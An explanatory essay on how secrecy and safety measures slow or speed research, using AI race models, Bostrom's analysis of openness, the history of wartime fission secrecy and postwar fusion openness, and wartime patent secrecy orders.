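# How secrecy and safety concerns slow or speed AI progress

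## How secrecy and safety concerns can change the speed of research

Researchers build on each other's results, so how fast a field advances depends partly on how quickly findings reach people who can use them. Secrecy interrupts this sharing of results. Safety concerns also change the speed of research, because they lead scientists, companies and governments to halt some work, check other work more carefully, and move people and money between tasks. Both secrecy and safety concerns have a long history in nuclear physics, cryptography, genetic engineering and the study of dangerous pathogens, and neither has always slowed research in those fields.

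AI research now faces both secrecy and safety concerns. For about a decade, large technology companies recruited academics by promising that they could keep publishing, and their results flowed back to universities. Semafor's 2024 article *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* described how that arrangement broke down after ChatGPT turned AI research into a commercial race. In 2026, leaders of some of the same companies called for slower development on safety grounds. Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that people in the industry usually object that a lab that slows down may lose its lead to a rival.

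### Whose pace, and pace of what

The frontier pace is the speed at which the most capable systems improve, including those a company uses internally but has not released. The field-wide pace is the speed at which the whole research community improves, including the groups behind the leaders. The two can differ, and outsiders learn about frontier progress late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical study of AI races, models this delay as a deployment lag, in which rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities only some time after the firm has them.

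A diffusion lag is the time between one group's discovery and its use by others. One rough measure is how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trail closed models. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

AI systems improve mainly because developers use more training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, and find better methods. Researchers call the second algorithmic progress and measure it by the compute it saves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines threefold progress in a year as matching last year's performance with a third of the compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows by a factor of about 5 a year, and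 that algorithmic progress adds a gain of 2 to 6 times a year. The estimate for algorithms is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, and attributes much of the gain to better training data.

Secrecy about methods does not change how many chips a company has, which limits its effect on the frontier. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They traced 80–90% of the performance of the top models to training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold at the frontier, while shared algorithmic progress was worth a factor of 7.5. Methods mattered much more for less capable models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score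 fell 50-fold. These findings suggest that withholding methods hurts followers more than leaders, although the main results rest on a single benchmark. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, finding that secret innovations could considerably slow developers with small budgets, though these developers would still catch up in the long run as long as some progress remained shared.

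Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a rival copy some of the stronger model's abilities without learning how its makers built it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that some version of this loop already operates. A lab that keeps its best model to itself therefore withholds a tool for research as well as a result.

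### How secrecy slows research, and how it speeds it

Secrecy most obviously duplicates effort, because several groups spend money finding what one of them already knows. It also means losing later work that would have built on a discovery. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, studied 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks, from superconductors to Formula 1 racing, and built a model that fits the pattern of new records. In the model, an innovator either starts afresh or refines the best solution so far. When innovators do both, the number of records after $n$ attempts grows roughly as $n/\ln n$. With fresh starts alone, it grows as $\ln n$. At a thousand attempts, the first expression is about 145 and the second about 7. These are growth rates, not forecasts, but they show how much the number of records depends on being able to see and refine the current best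 solution, which only its holder can do when it is secret.

Secrecy also shuts out critics. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes outside teams that must guess what the labs are doing internally, so secrecy slows safety research as well as work on capabilities. Some of the lost progress may only be delayed. A forum post, *A small observation about the AI arms race*, argues that several secretive labs could train a much stronger model by pooling their insights than any of them could alone. Progress would jump if the labs joined forces late.

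However, a company that cannot keep an idea to itself may earn little from it, and so may look for fewer ideas. Gan's model examines an extreme case of this. Three labs each choose how much compute to devote to research, a head start improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab would ruin all of them. In the calibrated version, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. If every lab published every finding at once, no lab could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace that a common rule would set, taking 69 months. Removing only the prize for speed gives 55 months, so the prize accounts for most of the difference. Delaying publication restores part of the head start, which makes labs speed up again to some extent.

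Those numbers describe a scenario in which Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their compute on research. The model also averages the labs' published research instead of adding it up, so three labs that pool their findings move no faster than one lab working alone at the same rate. This isolates the incentive to hurry by leaving out the gain from sharing.

Secrecy can also speed up rivals who fear they are behind. The best-known example is the wartime fear of a German atomic bomb. More recently, OpenAI reported that it began working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites this episode as evidence of how labs respond to signs of progress. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), concluded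 that researchers now have reason to stop sharing promising directions at all. Rivals who hear a rumour learn where to look but get no results to build on, so they may work faster while duplicating effort.

### How safety concerns slow research, and how they speed it

A moratorium is an agreed or imposed halt to work for a limited time. Pacing is a milder measure in which developers deliberately slow capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Testing also delays releases, safety teams take staff and compute that would otherwise go to capabilities, and complying with rules costs money.

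Such measures may delay a field by less than their size suggests. In Gan's model, a lab's stock of chips keeps growing while the lab holds back, so it does its later research with more compute. Cutting research's share of compute from 50% to 25% lengthens the 18-month period to only 22.1 months.

Safety work can also speed up research. Customers and governments accept a technology more readily when they trust it, funders pay for research that they think is responsible, and some scientists will join only a lab that takes the danger seriously. Avoiding an accident may matter most, since one bad accident can stop a whole field. Safety requirements can also lead labs to choose faster research. When Gan raised the share of compute that every lab must devote to safety from 5% to 25%, racing labs put all their remaining compute into research, raising its share from 50% to 75%. The probability of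 catastrophe still fell, from 75% to 53.6%, but the faster research offset part of the safety gain.

A lab that warns of a dangerous capability helps defenders prepare, but also tells competitors that it has probably made progress. In Ding's model, a rival speeds up after a warning only if dangerous findings are a strong enough sign that the lab has a lead worth chasing. Labs that would lose the most from being chased stay silent more often. Paying labs to report dangers brings more warnings, but in a wide range of cases it also makes each warning more likely to make a rival speed up.

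### Bostrom's analysis of openness

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, discussed these routes together when the leading labs still published much of their work. Bostrom used "openness" to mean releasing source code and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas as promptly as possible.

He expected openness to speed the spread and use of existing techniques in the short term, since one more person can use an idea at almost no cost. He thought the effect would be small because so much was already public. That premise has since weakened because labs now withhold more, so openness would release more.

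Over a period long enough for new research, openness also affects incentives, and Bostrom distinguishes between openness required of every developer and openness chosen by a single lab. A law or norm requiring openness might reduce investment, and he does not decide whether it would speed or slow progress. Some rewards for research would remain, since copying takes time and the originator of a public idea would still have a brief monopoly. Firms also do research partly to gain the skill to absorb other people's work, and the best young researchers prefer employers who let them publish. When a single lab chooses openness for unselfish reasons, his best guess is that progress speeds up, particularly in theory and in methods of production. But he also cites an economic model by Saint-Paul in which such generosity crowds out more private innovation than it adds.

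His long-term argument is mainly about danger. He thought marginal changes in openness would only modestly affect when advanced AI arrives, but would have a larger effect on how close the race is. If everyone has the same algorithms, only compute and data separate the competitors, and a leader can no longer stop without risking its lead. If making a finished system controllable takes six more months of work, a team that does this work in a close race loses the lead to a less careful one. The same happens if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

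He weighed this against the value of outside scrutiny, which should help safety work most because developers get less corrective feedback about safety than about performance and so fool themselves about it more easily. He therefore thought sharing safety techniques was unambiguously good, while sharing code and science in the last stages of development seemed risky. A lab could publish early and stop later, but its early openness would then not be a credible promise to share the eventual benefits.

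Bostrom argues that a secret lead gives a careful developer time to go slowly, but Gan argues that the desire for such a lead makes everyone hurry. Which effect is stronger depends on how large the lead is and who knows about it.

### What happens when rivals can see each other

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, built a model around that question. Two states compete to build a dangerous technology. Each has a research capability $x$, which chance determines, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety costs performance, so a state competes with $k = x - s$. State $i$ beats state $j$ with probability

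$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i}+e^{mk_j}}$$

where $m$, the decisiveness of the race, measures how much a small lead counts. The winner deploys the technology, and with probability $s$ no disaster follows. A safe victory is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 to both sides, and a rival's safe victory is worth $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ stands for the enmity between them.

In the limiting case where the better performer always wins and both sides know the gap in capability, $\Delta$, the leader chooses safety of $\Delta/\eta$, up to a maximum of 1, where $\eta$ is enmity. If enmity is 0.5, a leader who is 0.5 ahead can be perfectly safe, but one who is only 0.1 ahead chooses safety of 0.2, which means a disaster four times in five. Knowing the gap therefore leads states to take fewer risks when they are far apart and more when they are close. Over all possible pairs, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public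 knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are highly decisive. Otherwise, openness about capabilities makes the race safer and, in the model, slower, because each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit.

Their historical examples fit the pattern loosely. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed a close race, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and did not set off a race with its neighbours. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s fits less well. American planners believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and built missiles quickly, yet by 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Khrushchev had been bluffing, which the model does not account for.

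### Four labs and their ideas

The race model covers secrecy about a rival's progress. Secrecy about methods works differently, as a simple example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose four equal labs each find enough new ideas every year to multiply training efficiency by 1.3, and no two labs find the same idea. If they share everything immediately, each lab's efficiency grows by a factor of $1.3^4$, or about 2.9, per year. This is close to the factor of three at the low end of the estimates Epoch AI collected. If they never share, each lab's efficiency grows by a factor of 1.3 per year.

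Now let each lab hold its ideas back for exactly six months. After $t$ years a lab has its own ideas up to the present and the other three labs' ideas up to half a year ago:

$$1.3^{t} \times 1.3^{3(t-0.5)} = 1.3^{4t-1.5}$$

Yearly growth is still $1.3^4$. The missing 1.5 in the exponent is a one-time loss, equal to 0.375 years, or 4.5 months, of progress at a rate of 4 a year. Progress slows during the first six months of the new policy and then resumes its old rate, so anyone who measured only the growth rate afterwards would conclude that secrecy had not delayed progress.

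If one lab stops sharing its ideas while the other three continue, it still gets everyone else's ideas and keeps growing by a factor of 2.9 a year, so the pace at the frontier doesn't change. The other three labs slow to a factor of $1.3^3$, or about 2.2, a year.

Secrecy slows progress less when labs find the same ideas independently. If all four labs find half of their ideas at the same time, full sharing gives growth of $1.3^{2.5}$, or about 1.9 times, a year, and a six-month delay in sharing puts each lab 3.6 months behind. If all their ideas overlap, three quarters of the work is wasted and secrecy doesn't change the pace, unless sharing would let the labs divide the tasks between them. Tadepalli's growth equation accounts for overlap with an exponent on research effort. When the exponent is below one, doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress. A second term slows progress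 as the easy ideas run out.

In the opposite case, each discovery makes the next easier, as might happen when better AI does more of the research. Suppose every doubling of a lab's efficiency lets it find ideas a tenth faster. A fixed delay then does lasting harm, because labs that are behind also discover more slowly. After three years, each lab is about six months behind where it would have been with full sharing, and the gap is still widening.

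| Efficiency after three years (start = 1) | No overlap | Half the ideas overlap | No overlap, and discoveries speed up discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | 23 | 7.2 | 62 |
| Six-month delay | 16 | 5.9 | 25 |
| Permanent secrecy | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

These calculations assume that effort is fixed, which Bostrom and Gan deny. If six months of exclusive use made ideas profitable enough for each lab to raise its own rate from 1.3 to 1.35 times a year, then in the case without overlap or feedback, the field would make up for the delay in about three years and be faster from then on. Permanent secrecy would require a much larger increase to make up for its effects, since each lab would have to reach 2.9 times a year alone.

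Growth in training compute reduces the effect of secrecy. If compute grows fivefold a year in every case, compute and efficiency together double every 3.1 months under full sharing and every 4.4 months under permanent secrecy. Real ideas also vary more in size than a steady 1.3 implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. On that evidence, how much secrecy slows progress depends heavily on whether labs withhold the rare large idea or the many small ones.

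### The comparison that nobody can make

Researchers cannot know what effect secrecy or a safety measure had on a field, because they never see the same field without it. For example, on April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Soon afterwards, OpenAI expanded a cybersecurity access programme it had been running since February. Ding, whose theory predicts that warnings can provoke rivals, concedes that no one can tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

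More data of the same kind would not settle the question, because secrecy and safety measures are not adopted at random. Companies start to hide their methods when the methods become valuable, which is also when money and talent flow in, so a field can speed up after it becomes secretive even if secrecy held it back. Worry about safety likewise tends to rise when progress is fast. Secrecy also makes research speed harder to measure, because a lab that stops publishing has less visible output whether or not its research has slowed. The most informative cases are those in which a rule applied to some discoveries but not to similar ones, or in which archives later showed what researchers working in secret had known and when.

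## Nuclear research: fission kept secret, fusion made public

In 1939 and 1940, physicists withheld some results on nuclear fission and published others that were just as important. After the war, American investigators collected about 400 secret German reports, which show what German scientists knew and when they learned it.

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as that of uranium, when a neutron strikes it. Chemists in Berlin discovered it in December 1938. If each split releases enough neutrons to split further nuclei, a chain reaction follows, which can power a reactor or a bomb. In early 1939 nobody knew whether fission released enough neutrons to sustain one.

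### Szilard's campaign and Joliot's refusal

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs his campaign for secrecy from letters and interviews. In 1935 Szilard suggested that physicists in England, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. British physicists found the idea alien to science, and when he patented his ideas, they suspected he wanted money.

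By 1939 Szilard was in New York, where Enrico Fermi of Columbia University was the leading nuclear physicist. Fermi's first response to the idea of keeping fission work secret was "Nuts!" According to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10% and thought the cautious course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume that a chain reaction would happen.

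On February 2, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose laboratory was likely to try the same experiments. He warned that a cable about secrecy might follow. No cable came in the following weeks, and in March the Paris group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing but had asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay publishing their papers.

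Szilard's friends then cabled Paris a fuller plan. Authors would still send papers to journals, so the date of receipt would prove who came first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists promised support.

Joliot refused because he disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. Fermi had written to him two days after Szilard did, without mentioning secrecy. If the French kept quiet and others published, the French could lose the credit and then the money for developing nuclear power, which they expected long before any bomb. They also thought private copies would reach Germany anyway. The secret seemed to be out already, because an American news service had wrongly reported that a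 group in Washington had made the French discovery first.

In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany soon wrote to their governments, and official research programmes followed. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, part of an official American history, says that self-censorship largely collapsed when Joliot refused. But it had nearly worked. Weart notes that only the Paris and Columbia groups were then doing this kind of experiment, so an agreement between them would have covered nearly everyone who mattered, at least for a while.

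### How the journals came to hold papers back

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard himself benefited from open publication. Early in 1940 he read a French paper on uranium and water and concluded from its data that a reactor using graphite should work.

Szilard sent his calculations to the *Physical Review* in February and asked the editor not to print them yet. He also used the paper as a threat. He recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he planned to tell the government he would publish unless it asked him not to and took some action on uranium. Officials suggested that physicists censor themselves. Szilard saw that this was hardest on young physicists, who needed publications to make a name, and proposed paying them compensation. Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, held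 back his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof.

In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton worked out that a uranium reactor would produce a new element, now called plutonium, which might also undergo fission. Szilard persuaded him to delay publishing this. But on June 15 the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the same process without seeing its connection to bombs.

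Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to journal editors, proposing that they send him fission papers before printing them. A committee would circulate the sensitive ones to a few researchers and publish them later with their original dates. Within weeks this voluntary scheme covered American fission research. Fermi later remarked that physicists, not generals or security officers, had started nuclear secrecy.

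The paper reporting the discovery of plutonium was dated January 1941, but secrecy delayed its publication until 1946. That April, the editor of the *Physical Review* received an army statement supporting the release of withheld research that no longer threatened national security (APS News, 2024).

### The graphite measurement

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen and was very scarce. In spring 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and got a very low figure. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the figure secret. Fermi lost his temper, but the head of their department took Szilard's side.

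In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg made a similar measurement and got a much higher figure. The Germans relied on heavy water and never had enough. Weart concluded that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the United States might classify AI research, quotes a version of this story from a 2002 history of classification.

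Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject the usual explanation. Both countries' physicists measured how far neutrons travelled through graphite and worked out the absorption from

$$\sigma_a = \frac{1}{3N^2\sigma_s L^2}$$

where $\sigma_a$ is the strength of absorption, $N$ is the number of carbon atoms in a given volume, $\sigma_s$ is how strongly carbon scatters neutrons and $L$ is the distance. Both sides relied on a scattering value that was about a fifth too low, which made the absorption look too high. Park and colleagues recalculated the figures, in millibarns, the unit physicists use for such probabilities:

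| Material | Wartime figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, which Bothe tested | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| An early American graphite (AGX) | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Graphite made for the first American reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | 7.5 (Bothe), 4.9 (American, 1942) | 3.2 |

Even after correction, the German graphite absorbed nearly twice as many neutrons as the American reactor graphite, mainly because it contained more boron, which absorbs them strongly. Bothe tried to allow for impurities by burning a sample and testing the ash, but much of the boron had escaped as gas. Fermi had run the same test two weeks earlier and also found less boron than he expected. Szilard guessed why, but a physicist at their graphite supplier dismissed the idea.

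German secrecy also helped to preserve the error. Wilhelm Hanle of Göttingen found the boron within months, but the German army distributed reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of the finding directly. With Hanle's result and a better scattering value, Bothe could have calculated 5.0 millibarns for pure carbon, almost the same as the figure the Americans used.

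The best argument for the traditional story is that Fermi's unpublished 1940 figure was 3.0 millibarns, exactly what Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear theorist, had predicted. Seeing it in print might have made the Germans distrust Bothe's result. But by February 1942 the German army knew that boron had contaminated the sample. It still rejected graphite because it thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make. The Americans had found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and could commandeer a manufacturer. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of coke.

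A Siemens manager said after the war that the company could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940, but the first American reactor used more than 350 tonnes of graphite. Publishing the withheld figure might have kept German physicists interested in graphite for longer, but they would still have lacked the material.

The plutonium letter is a useful comparison because that secret did get out. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, say that the letter showed German scientists a route to a bomb that avoided the very difficult separation of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most readily. The German army's 1942 review praised the prospects of the new explosive but reported no work on it. No one in Germany wrote an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum of March 1940, in which two refugee physicists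 in Britain explained how a uranium bomb could work. Popp and colleagues conclude that a German bomb programme never started. The historian Mark Walker thinks German scientists tried as hard as they could with the resources available, though he agrees that the state never made the necessary industrial effort. On either view, one more published measurement would probably not have been enough for Germany to build a bomb.

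### Missing papers and Soviet spies

Secrecy can also reveal that there is something to hide. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron, and published a short report in the *Physical Review*. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then in the air force, searched a library in Voronezh for responses to the report. He found none, and noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin in April, urging him to start a Soviet programme.

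The inference was correct, although the silence had other possible causes. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's history blog, suggests that the Soviet pact with Hitler had given Americans a reason not to reply. It is also unclear how much the letter achieved. *Sonia and the Quebec Agreement* reports that the spy John Cairncross had been copying secret British documents for Moscow since 1941, so the Soviet government had better evidence than the silence. In September 1942, it ordered uranium research to resume.

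Scientists drew the opposite conclusion about Germany. According to Popp and colleagues, German journals printed about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by the people a bomb project would have needed. Rudolf Peierls, who co-wrote the British memorandum, read the German journals for the first few years of the war and found no sign of a large programme. In 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, thought that one revealing German paper might be a deliberate deception. A government that wants to hide a programme therefore has a reason to let its scientists keep publishing other work.

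Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, physicists at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, separately passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists copied it for their first test in August 1949. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, the historian David Holloway estimated that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which implies that spying sped them up by two to three years. His estimate is consistent with their 1951 test of a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design.

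Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the saving was so large, because Soviet scientists had to check everything the spies sent. But he accepts that espionage spared them a great deal of uncertainty. They feared execution if the test failed, and having two independent copies of the design gave them confidence that it wasn't a trick. The stolen plutonium design also suited their materials. The Western allies had bought up the best uranium ore, and the Soviet Union's poorer ore was easier to turn into plutonium than into bomb-grade uranium.

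The United States also published useful information. The Smyth Report, its official account of the bomb project, came out within days of the bombing of Hiroshima, and Soviet engineers used it as a guide to which methods were worth trying. Holloway stresses that they could use all this material because Soviet physics was already strong. The Soviet Union was only a few years behind, and the stolen information saved it time.

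### The race that America imagined

Fear of a German bomb sped up the American project more than any leak could have. While officials felt no urgency, little happened. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that nobody in the United States ran any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium between June 1939 and the spring of 1940. His group was waiting for $6,000 from the government to buy materials.

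Once Britain and the United States believed they were in a race, they spent far more than Germany. The Manhattan Project, the American programme, cost about $2 billion and employed 125,000 people at its peak. Popp and colleagues cite an estimate of 10 million marks for the whole German effort. At the 1940 exchange rate, that is about $4 million, or one five-hundredth of the American figure.

German leaders felt no such pressure. After the defeat of France in 1940, they expected to win without new weapons, and German intelligence apparently never noticed the huge American factories. American secrecy may have slowed Germany more by hiding the programme's existence than by hiding any particular measurement. But German secrecy meant the Americans could not rule out a rival programme. By 1944 the American project had too much momentum to stop, and it continued after Germany surrendered in May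 1945.

No one knows how much later the United States would have built the bomb if it had not feared a German one. A peacetime Congress would have been less willing to spend $2 billion on an unproven weapon, so the delay could easily have been several years. The United States was ahead, but it moved faster because it wrongly believed it had a serious competitor.

### What secrecy cost inside the Manhattan Project

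Secrecy obstructed American scientists even before the Manhattan Project began. In spring 1940 the chairman of the government's uranium committee wanted to leave Szilard and Fermi out of a meeting about their own work because the subject was secret. They attended after an intermediary protested. In June the chairman dissolved an advisory group because some of its members were recent immigrants, and by Szilard's account uranium work stood still for six months.

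General Leslie Groves, who took charge of the Manhattan Project in 1942, made compartmentalisation its central security rule, so that staff would know only what their own task required. He feared spies, but the historian Alex Wellerstein notes that he also wanted to hide the project and its budget from Congress. After the war Szilard argued that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, because people who each knew different facts about uranium-235 could not put them together. Szilard disliked Groves intensely and had no way to test that figure.

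In his talk "Los Alamos from Below", the physicist Richard Feynman described how secrecy created a danger at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee plant that produced enriched uranium. Staff there did not know that uranium dissolved in water can start a chain reaction in much smaller amounts than dry metal, and some of their storage arrangements were dangerous. Los Alamos had to insist on telling them the physics before they could redesign the plant safely.

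Feynman also ran a group of young soldiers who did calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them the purpose, they began to work nights and invent better methods, and solved nine problems in three months, nine times the previous rate. Part of the gain came from learning to run several problems at once.

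Oppenheimer had already persuaded Groves to relax the rule for scientists at Los Alamos. They could discuss the whole problem and attend a regular colloquium, while guards, censors and the remote site were meant to keep the information from leaving. Free discussion sped up the American project because designing the bomb required chemists, explosives experts and theorists to solve each other's problems. It also let Fuchs and Hall learn a great deal, and what they passed on sped up the Soviet project.

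### Kantrowitz's case against long-term secrecy

In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz used the Manhattan Project in a wider argument about secrecy. He accepted that secrecy can bring quick gains, since rivals cannot copy a technology or prepare defences against it, but argued that the harm builds up later. A secret project can't easily call in outside experts to settle a technical dispute, so the most powerful person tends to win. He contrasted ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone important, with "cherished" errors, which powerful people protect for money or prestige. Cherished errors can survive for years in a secret project because it lacks the public criticism that removes them in open science.

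Secrecy also hides waste and corruption, and people who get used to them carry the habit into their next project. An open society that adopts secrecy in an emergency avoids most of this at first, because its scientists still have the habits of open research and a common danger keeps them honest. Kantrowitz thought that the United States would have done much worse in the Second World War if it had entered the war with a long-established secrecy system.

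The essay offers little evidence for its most important claim, that the harm keeps growing. If secrecy does a fixed amount of harm, a government may reasonably accept it for as long as the advantage lasts. Intelligence agencies and defence contractors worked in secret from the 1950s to the 1980s without becoming obviously worse, though changes in their budgets make the comparison difficult. Private companies also develop products in secret, but they may avoid the decay Kantrowitz described because customers eventually test what they make. A secret weapons project can avoid such a test for a long time.

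The Manhattan Project can't settle the question because it lasted only a few years and had almost unlimited money. Secrecy kept the boron result from Bothe, which blocked a correction early, before any gradual decline could have begun.

### Fusion: from secret programmes to shared machines

Fusion joins light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones. To produce useful power, it needs a plasma, a gas of charged particles, at around a hundred million degrees. Magnetic fields can keep the plasma away from the walls of a machine. Kantrowitz and a colleague at an American aeronautics laboratory had tried a version of this in 1938, without success.

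In the early 1950s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each set up secret fusion programmes, partly because neutrons from a fusion reactor could be used to make plutonium. The American programme began partly because the Argentine president, Juan Perón, wrongly announced in March 1951 that a scientist working for him had achieved controlled fusion. The news prompted the Princeton astronomer Lyman Spitzer to design a fusion machine, the stellarator, and the US government was funding it within months. In the Soviet Union, Andrei Sakharov and Igor Tamm had already proposed what became the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which an electric current through the plasma helps to confine it.

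The secrecy began to break down in April 1956, when Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet nuclear programme, lectured on Soviet fusion experiments at Harwell, the British nuclear laboratory. He warned that neutrons from such experiments did not prove that true fusion was occurring. In January 1958 Harwell nevertheless announced that neutrons from its own machine, ZETA, probably came from fusion, and within months it had to withdraw the claim. That September, at a United Nations conference in Geneva, the three governments released most of their research. Their scientists found that they had tried many of the same designs and met the same instabilities, so secrecy had caused them to duplicate work.

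Opening the files did not bring rapid success. Plasmas kept escaping much faster than physicists had hoped through most of the 1960s. Western laboratories knew about the tokamak but preferred their own machines. Then in 1968 the Soviet physicist Lev Artsimovich reported temperatures of about ten million degrees in a tokamak called T-3, which also held its heat much better than rival designs. Many Western physicists doubted the result because the Soviet team had measured the temperature indirectly.

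Artsimovich invited a British team to check the Soviet claim. In 1969 physicists from the Culham laboratory took a laser and several tonnes of equipment to Moscow and shone the laser through the plasma. The faster electrons move, the more they spread the wavelengths of the light they scatter, so the spread gives a direct measurement of their temperature. The British results confirmed the claim. Princeton converted its largest stellarator into a tokamak, which was running by 1970, and laboratories in other countries soon built their own.

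Access to the T-3 machine thus achieved in about a year what ten years of published papers had not. Under the secrecy of the early 1950s, Western laboratories could not have inspected it and might not even have heard of it. Openness probably saved them years of work on worse-performing designs.

Making fusion research public did not make the remaining physics easy. Physicists went from discovering fission to exploding a bomb in less than seven years, mostly in secret, while more than six decades of open fusion research have not produced a power station. That contrast is weak evidence about the effect of secrecy, because the technical problems are so different. A fission chain reaction sustains itself once engineers have enough suitable material in the right arrangement. A fusion plasma keeps losing heat in ways that physicists found hard to predict, and each larger machine takes years to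 build.

Laser fusion is a closer comparison. The United States kept much of it classified until 1993 because its physics resembles that of hydrogen bombs. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser energy at a fuel pellet, which released 3.15 megajoules. No tokamak had by then produced more than about two thirds of the heating power put into it. The more secretive branch therefore passed break-even first, but it had funding from the nuclear weapons programme, and its lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid for that shot. Money and physics explain more of the difference than secrecy does. The clearest effect of openness came in the two years after Artsimovich's announcement, when laboratories that had spent a decade on other machines switched to tokamaks.

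## Measured effects of withholding knowledge: wartime patents, genes and laboratory mice

In some fields outside nuclear physics, economists have studied restrictions that covered some discoveries but not similar ones, and compared how much later work each group attracted. Most of these studies measure later work by counting citations. A patent or paper is usually closely related to the earlier work it cites, but its authors may not have learned anything from that work.

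### Secrecy orders on wartime patents

In July 1940 the US Congress allowed the Patent Office to keep an invention secret for as long as its disclosure might harm national defence. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) traces what happened to these inventions. Patent examiners picked out applications that seemed relevant to defence, and staff from four wartime agencies reviewed them. If any agency recommended secrecy, the Patent Office suspended the application and forbade the inventor to disclose the invention, with no right of appeal. From 1941, violators risked two years in prison. Inventors could offer their work to the government and ask for payment later.

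The Patent Office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, roughly one for every 25 patents filed, covering subjects including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It cancelled almost all of them on November 30, 1945. Gross found about three quarters of the orders in archives and excluded the Manhattan Project's patents, most of which stayed secret.

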